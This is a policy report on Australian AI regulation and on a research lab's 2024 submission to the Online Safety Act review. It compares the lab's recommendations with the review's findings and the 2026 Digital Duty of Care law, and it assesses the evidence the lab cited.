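The government settled the question for the time being in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. It dropped separate mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws, which it would amend where it found gaps. It also announced an AI Safety Institute to test systems, monitor risks and share its findings. The institute can advise regulators that a system is dangerous, but it cannot fine the system's developer. High-risk AI therefore remained subject to binding law, but not to the testing and record-keeping duties proposed in 2024.

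Australian copyright law had no exception that let companies train AI on protected works without permission, but the Productivity Commission had raised the possibility of creating one. In a 2025 article, Powles and the writer Anna Funder described AI companies' use of books, music and art as theft. The article was their own work, not a lab submission. The government ruled out the exception in October 2025. Many writers, publishers and musicians had campaigned against it, so the decision cannot be attributed to one article.

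The government responded to the Senate committee's report in March 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported. The National AI Plan had rejected the committee's central recommendation three months before the response. In August 2026, Parliament set up a joint committee on AI.

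## The 2024 submission on the Online Safety Act and its outcome

In 2024 the lab made its fullest case for binding duties on online platforms, in submission 165 to the statutory review of the Online Safety Act. The Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory AI guardrails in December 2025, but it moved towards stricter rules for platforms. In November 2026 Parliament passed a law that makes companies responsible for preventing foreseeable harm on their services.

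Powles and Kate Sim led the submission. Sim was about to take charge of the lab's research programme on children's online safety and privacy. She had come from Google, where she oversaw product policy on grooming, blackmail with intimate images, and the sharing of such images without consent.

### What the Act regulates

The Online Safety Act 2021, in force since January 2022, mostly deals with harmful material after someone has posted it. People can complain to the eSafety Commissioner about the cyberbullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult or the sharing of intimate images without consent, and the commissioner can order a service to take the material down. A fourth scheme, the Online Content Scheme, covers illegal and restricted material, from child sexual abuse material to pornography. Its industry codes and standards apply to eight sections of the online industry, including social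 media, messaging and hosting.

The government also sets Basic Online Safety Expectations. The commissioner can require a company to report on whether it meets them, but cannot penalise it for falling short.

In November 2023 the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, brought the Act's review forward by a year and appointed Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of the competition regulator, to conduct it. Rickard received 169 substantive submissions and made 67 recommendations in the Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024).

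### Different harms under one heading

Powles and Sim thought the Act's stated aims, to improve and promote online safety, were too vague to guide anyone. They argued that the Act lumps together harms with different causes, treats all users alike and concentrates on individual pieces of content. They blamed much of this on the priority policymakers give to detecting child sexual abuse material, and said that deleting images does little about cyberbullying or the abuse of adults. Their first recommendation was to define each problem separately and consult frontline experts on what keeps children safe.

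The Lab also argued that the number of images detected and deleted does not show how much abuse was prevented, because the legal category is so broad that it can include a parent's innocent photograph or a picture that a teenager took. Software cannot tell from an image how or why someone made it, and a company that must report everything in the category may get young people who have harmed nobody into trouble.

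This is a good objection to classifiers, which estimate whether a new image is illegal. It is much weaker against hash matching, in which a service compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that people have already identified as abuse. Removing those images also matters to the victims, whether or not it helps prevent abuse.

### Product features and advertising

Second, the submission argued that the law should regulate what a product does, whatever type of service its owner claims to run. The Act puts ChatRoulette, which connects strangers at random, in the same category as Signal, a private messaging app. Powles and Sim also wanted the categories to cover educational technology, because its makers answer to the schools that pay them rather than to the children who use it.

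The Lab also warned that companies choose whichever label suits them, citing Apple's app store, where dating apps appear under "Lifestyle" or "Social Networking". But those are Apple's categories, so the example does not show that anyone had used a label to avoid the Act.

Random matching illustrates the argument. Apps that pair strangers for conversation earn their money from advertising, so more users and more data about them mean more income. This gives the companies a reason to make matching quick and to let almost anyone in. Blocking, muting and filtering contacts would make users safer, but Powles and Sim said these apps do not provide them adequately. A regulator that looks only at content has to wait until somebody sends something illegal, but one that looks at features can check beforehand whether the app pairs adults with children.

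A US court had already accepted similar reasoning. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon let a lawsuit against the matching site Omegle proceed because the claims concerned the product's design, not what users had written. Omegle closed the next year.

In their third recommendation, Powles and Sim listed other features to assess under the Act: social mapping, recommender algorithms, algorithmic feeds and advertisements in private messages. They traced these to the "surveillance business model", the lab's term for earning advertising income by collecting and using data about users. The link to advertising is plausible. They also wrote that companies offering random matching often target young users on purpose, but the footnote to that claim gives no evidence, only a remark that the practice needs more study.

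### Duties before release

Powles and Sim wanted terms of use to play a very small part in regulation, because few people read them and companies write them to protect themselves. The decisions that affect safety come earlier, when staff design a product and choose its default settings. The submission's fifth recommendation would therefore require safety by design before release, along with risk assessments and independent audits. Companies would also have to explain their safety tools in plain language.

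The commissioner's new industry standards already required risk assessments, but Powles and Sim called the requirement "vague and tame". The audits matter because a company that assesses its own product can overlook whatever would be expensive to fix. The submission does not specify who would choose and pay the auditors, or what penalty a company would face for ignoring them.

### Age checks, message scanning and education

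Age assurance was the lab's main example of technology that does not work as its sellers claim. Powles and Sim wrote that it makes mistakes, has racial and gender biases, and puts everyone's sensitive data at risk. They were equally critical of client-side scanning, in which software on a phone inspects a message before it is encrypted. End-to-end encryption is supposed to let only the sender and recipient read a message. Scanning adds a third party that can inspect it, and a government could later make that party look for other kinds of content.

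Powles and Sim's sixth recommendation was to avoid "disproven" age assurance and support better sex education, since teenagers often look for pornography out of curiosity that schools and parents fail to satisfy. The seventh was to make resilience one of the Act's aims and to have companies build it into the controls they give users. They cited interviews in which young people said they wanted better conversations about sex and relationships. The interviews show a demand for education, but not that it prevents more harm than age checks would. A government could also do both.

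### Whether the lab met its own standard of evidence

Powles and Sim counted fewer than five footnotes citing peer-reviewed research among the 129 in the review's issues paper, and called it "reckless and irresponsible" to extend the Act on such a basis. The count is a crude measure, because an issues paper mostly describes existing law and lists questions. Their criticism of the industry standards, which impose actual duties, is more serious. The commissioner's analysis had cited an advocacy group's survey of the messaging apps used by people who look for abuse material, but that survey cannot show how most people use those apps.

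Their fourth recommendation was to commission independent reviews of the research and to work with organisations that support victims directly, in preference to groups that only campaign. But their own claims about pornography fall short of the standard they set:

- They wrote that there was little evidence that pornography had become more violent. Their source was a book from 2008, which cannot describe what teenagers were seeing in 2024.
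- They wrote that there was no scientific evidence that pornography causes unhealthy sexual behaviour in young people. The footnote cites work on the exchange of intimate images and on measuring positive sexuality, which is a different subject. In 2016 Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg reviewed twenty years of research and found that adolescents' use of pornography was associated with sexual aggression, although the studies could not establish which caused which. "Unproven" would have been fair.
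- They dismissed "media effects" theory as pseudoscience. Researchers have indeed abandoned the idea that people simply copy what they see, but the effects of media remain an ordinary field of study.

The evidence on age checks is better but thin. The submission relies mainly on one peer-reviewed article, which it cites for the finding that facial analysis is more accurate on lighter skin and on female faces. But a few weeks earlier, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested six age-estimation programs and found that errors were almost always larger for female faces. It also found that the technology had improved over ten years. Neither result covers identity document checks, so neither could show that age assurance as a whole doesn't work.

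Powles and Sim were right to ask who profits from these tools, but they described Thorn, a non-profit that sells detection software, as a for-profit company.

### The regulator and child-protection groups

Neither the commissioner nor any child-protection group appears to have responded directly to the submission, though their general positions conflict with parts of it. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told Samarthya-Howard (2024) that her office had been the only regulator of its kind for its first seven years, so "there was no playbook". This partly answers the submission's complaint about evidence, since nobody could study online safety regulation before it existed, but it does not explain the neglect of older research on children and on preventing abuse.

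The commissioner had been more cautious about age checks than the submission suggests. Her 2023 roadmap on age verification for pornography recommended a pilot before any requirement, along with education. Powles and Sim partly agreed with her on encryption. They welcomed her acceptance that companies could not be made to interfere with it, but her office also maintains that encryption can hide abuse and hinder investigations.

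International Justice Mission (IJM), a charity that works against livestreamed child abuse, wanted more emphasis on abuse material. In *Online Safety Act Review Recommendations Should be Adopted and Prioritised*, IJM Australia welcomed Rickard's proposals for stronger duties to prevent such material and for tougher enforcement. IJM Australia (2024) had consulted survivors on its own recommendations to the review.

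Powles and Sim accepted that survivors' accounts are valuable but said lawmakers cannot generalise from them. This is true for estimating how common a harm is, but a few good accounts may be enough to show that a feature is dangerous. They also claimed that none of the advocacy groups policymakers often cite supports survivors directly, but one group they had named, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, does help survivors, including by getting images of them removed.

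### The age assurance trial and the minimum age

In November 2024, five months after submissions closed, Parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. Powles and Sim had written that the scientific community was "vocal and clear" in opposing such limits. Their sources hardly established a consensus, but more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter against a ban in October 2024.

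The government had also commissioned a trial of age assurance, which reported in 2025, after Parliament had passed the law. Its report concluded that companies could check ages in Australia privately and effectively, although no single method suited every service. Age estimates based on faces were least reliable for people within two or three years of an age limit, which is a serious weakness for a law that has to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. They were also less accurate for some groups, including people with darker skin. Some providers were preparing to keep more personal data than they needed, in case regulators or police asked for it.

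These results contradict the lab's word "disproven" but support its warnings about error, bias and privacy. The lab's point about commercial interests also applies to the trial, because a British company that certifies age checks ran it.

Critics of the minimum age also argued that removing children would give platforms less reason to make their services safer, according to WUSF (2024). The government has since sought stronger powers to enforce the minimum age. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would double the fines, according to *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) by the Institute of Public Affairs, which opposed the bill. A Senate committee backed the bill in August, according to So's *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (2026).

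### From the review to the digital duty of care

Rickard's main recommendation was a single duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government committed to this in November 2024 but did not respond to the whole review until 14 April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). It published a draft bill in September and allowed two weeks for comment. Smalley (2026) reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that Parliament passed the law on 25 November. The table below compares the lab's recommendations with Rickard's report and with the minimum age and duty of care laws. Some details in the last column come from the contents of *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the Senate Environment and Communications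 Legislation Committee's report on the bill from shortly before the final vote.

| The lab's recommendation | Rickard's report, 2024 | Legislation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define each harm separately and consult frontline experts | More detailed aims and five categories of harm, under one duty | The bill defined seriously harmful material and material harmful to children |
| 2. Revise the eight industry sections | Four broader categories, with heavier duties for services with the most users or the most risk | The duty covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots |
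| 3. Assess harmful features | Recommender systems and messages from strangers count as risk factors | Risk assessments cover addictive features, and users can leave algorithmic feeds |
| 4. Use independent research and direct support organisations | Authorised researchers get access to company data | The bill included data access schemes |
| 5. Require safety by design, risk assessment and audits | All three, with audits when the regulator orders them | Annual written risk assessments |
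| 6. Avoid age assurance and support sex education | Age assurance is one way to protect children | A minimum age for social media accounts and proof of age for pornography |
| 7. Promote resilience | User empowerment becomes an aim of the Act, with more safety education | Mandatory tools that give users control over their feeds |

The report and the lab agree most closely on risk and design. Rickard also shared the lab's view of advertising, writing that platforms make money by keeping people online and that sensational content helps them do it. But none of the 67 recommendations regulates advertising itself. On educational technology, the report tends towards the opposite view from the lab's. It suggests that providers working under contract to a government or business may have lighter obligations, though they must still design their services safely.

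The two differ most on surveillance. Rickard treated encryption as a risk factor and said companies must find ways to detect abuse material despite it. Rickard also recommended that services collect a phone number from anyone opening an account, and that the government recognise makers of online safety technology, the industry Powles and Sim distrusted.

Rickard, the reviewer, read every submission, including the lab's. The report cites Reset.Tech Australia, IJM and an industry association, but not the lab, when it discusses the Act's aims, the industry categories, the case for a duty of care and risk assessment. Later chapters may cite the lab.

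The overlap has simpler explanations than the lab's influence. The review's terms of reference included the question of a duty of care months before the lab wrote its submission, and Britain and the European Union already had similar laws. Reset.Tech Australia called for the duty in a submission that Rickard quotes at length, and the Human Rights Law Centre also called for it in its *Submission to the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*. Per Capita, in its *Submission to the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024), argued as the lab did that the Act deals with content and neglects the systems that create risk. Powles and Sim did not ask for a duty of care by name.

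The 2026 law is nevertheless much closer to the lab's idea of binding regulation than the Act it amends. According to Mallesons (2026), which describes the draft, it replaces the existing industry codes and the unenforceable Expectations. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that fines can reach A$109 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, and that users can sue companies themselves, a right the Greens secured in return for their votes. The Opposition said the law's concepts of harm were undefined. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026), a US technology policy institute objected that the bill's enforcement powers threaten encryption. Powles and Sim would probably share that worry. UTS (2026) published the opposite complaint, that the draft duty would not in practice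 cover risks to democracy and fundamental rights, which European law covers.

The law's effect on random matching will depend on enforcement. Sinha (2026) lists design features from the draft, including recommender systems and endless feeds, but not advertisements in private messages or the pairing of strangers. However, the general duty covers risks from a service's features and tools, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The commissioner could therefore argue that an app which pairs adults with children has failed to prevent a foreseeable harm. The duty would be harder to use against the advertising income that the lab says gives the company a reason to build the app that way.
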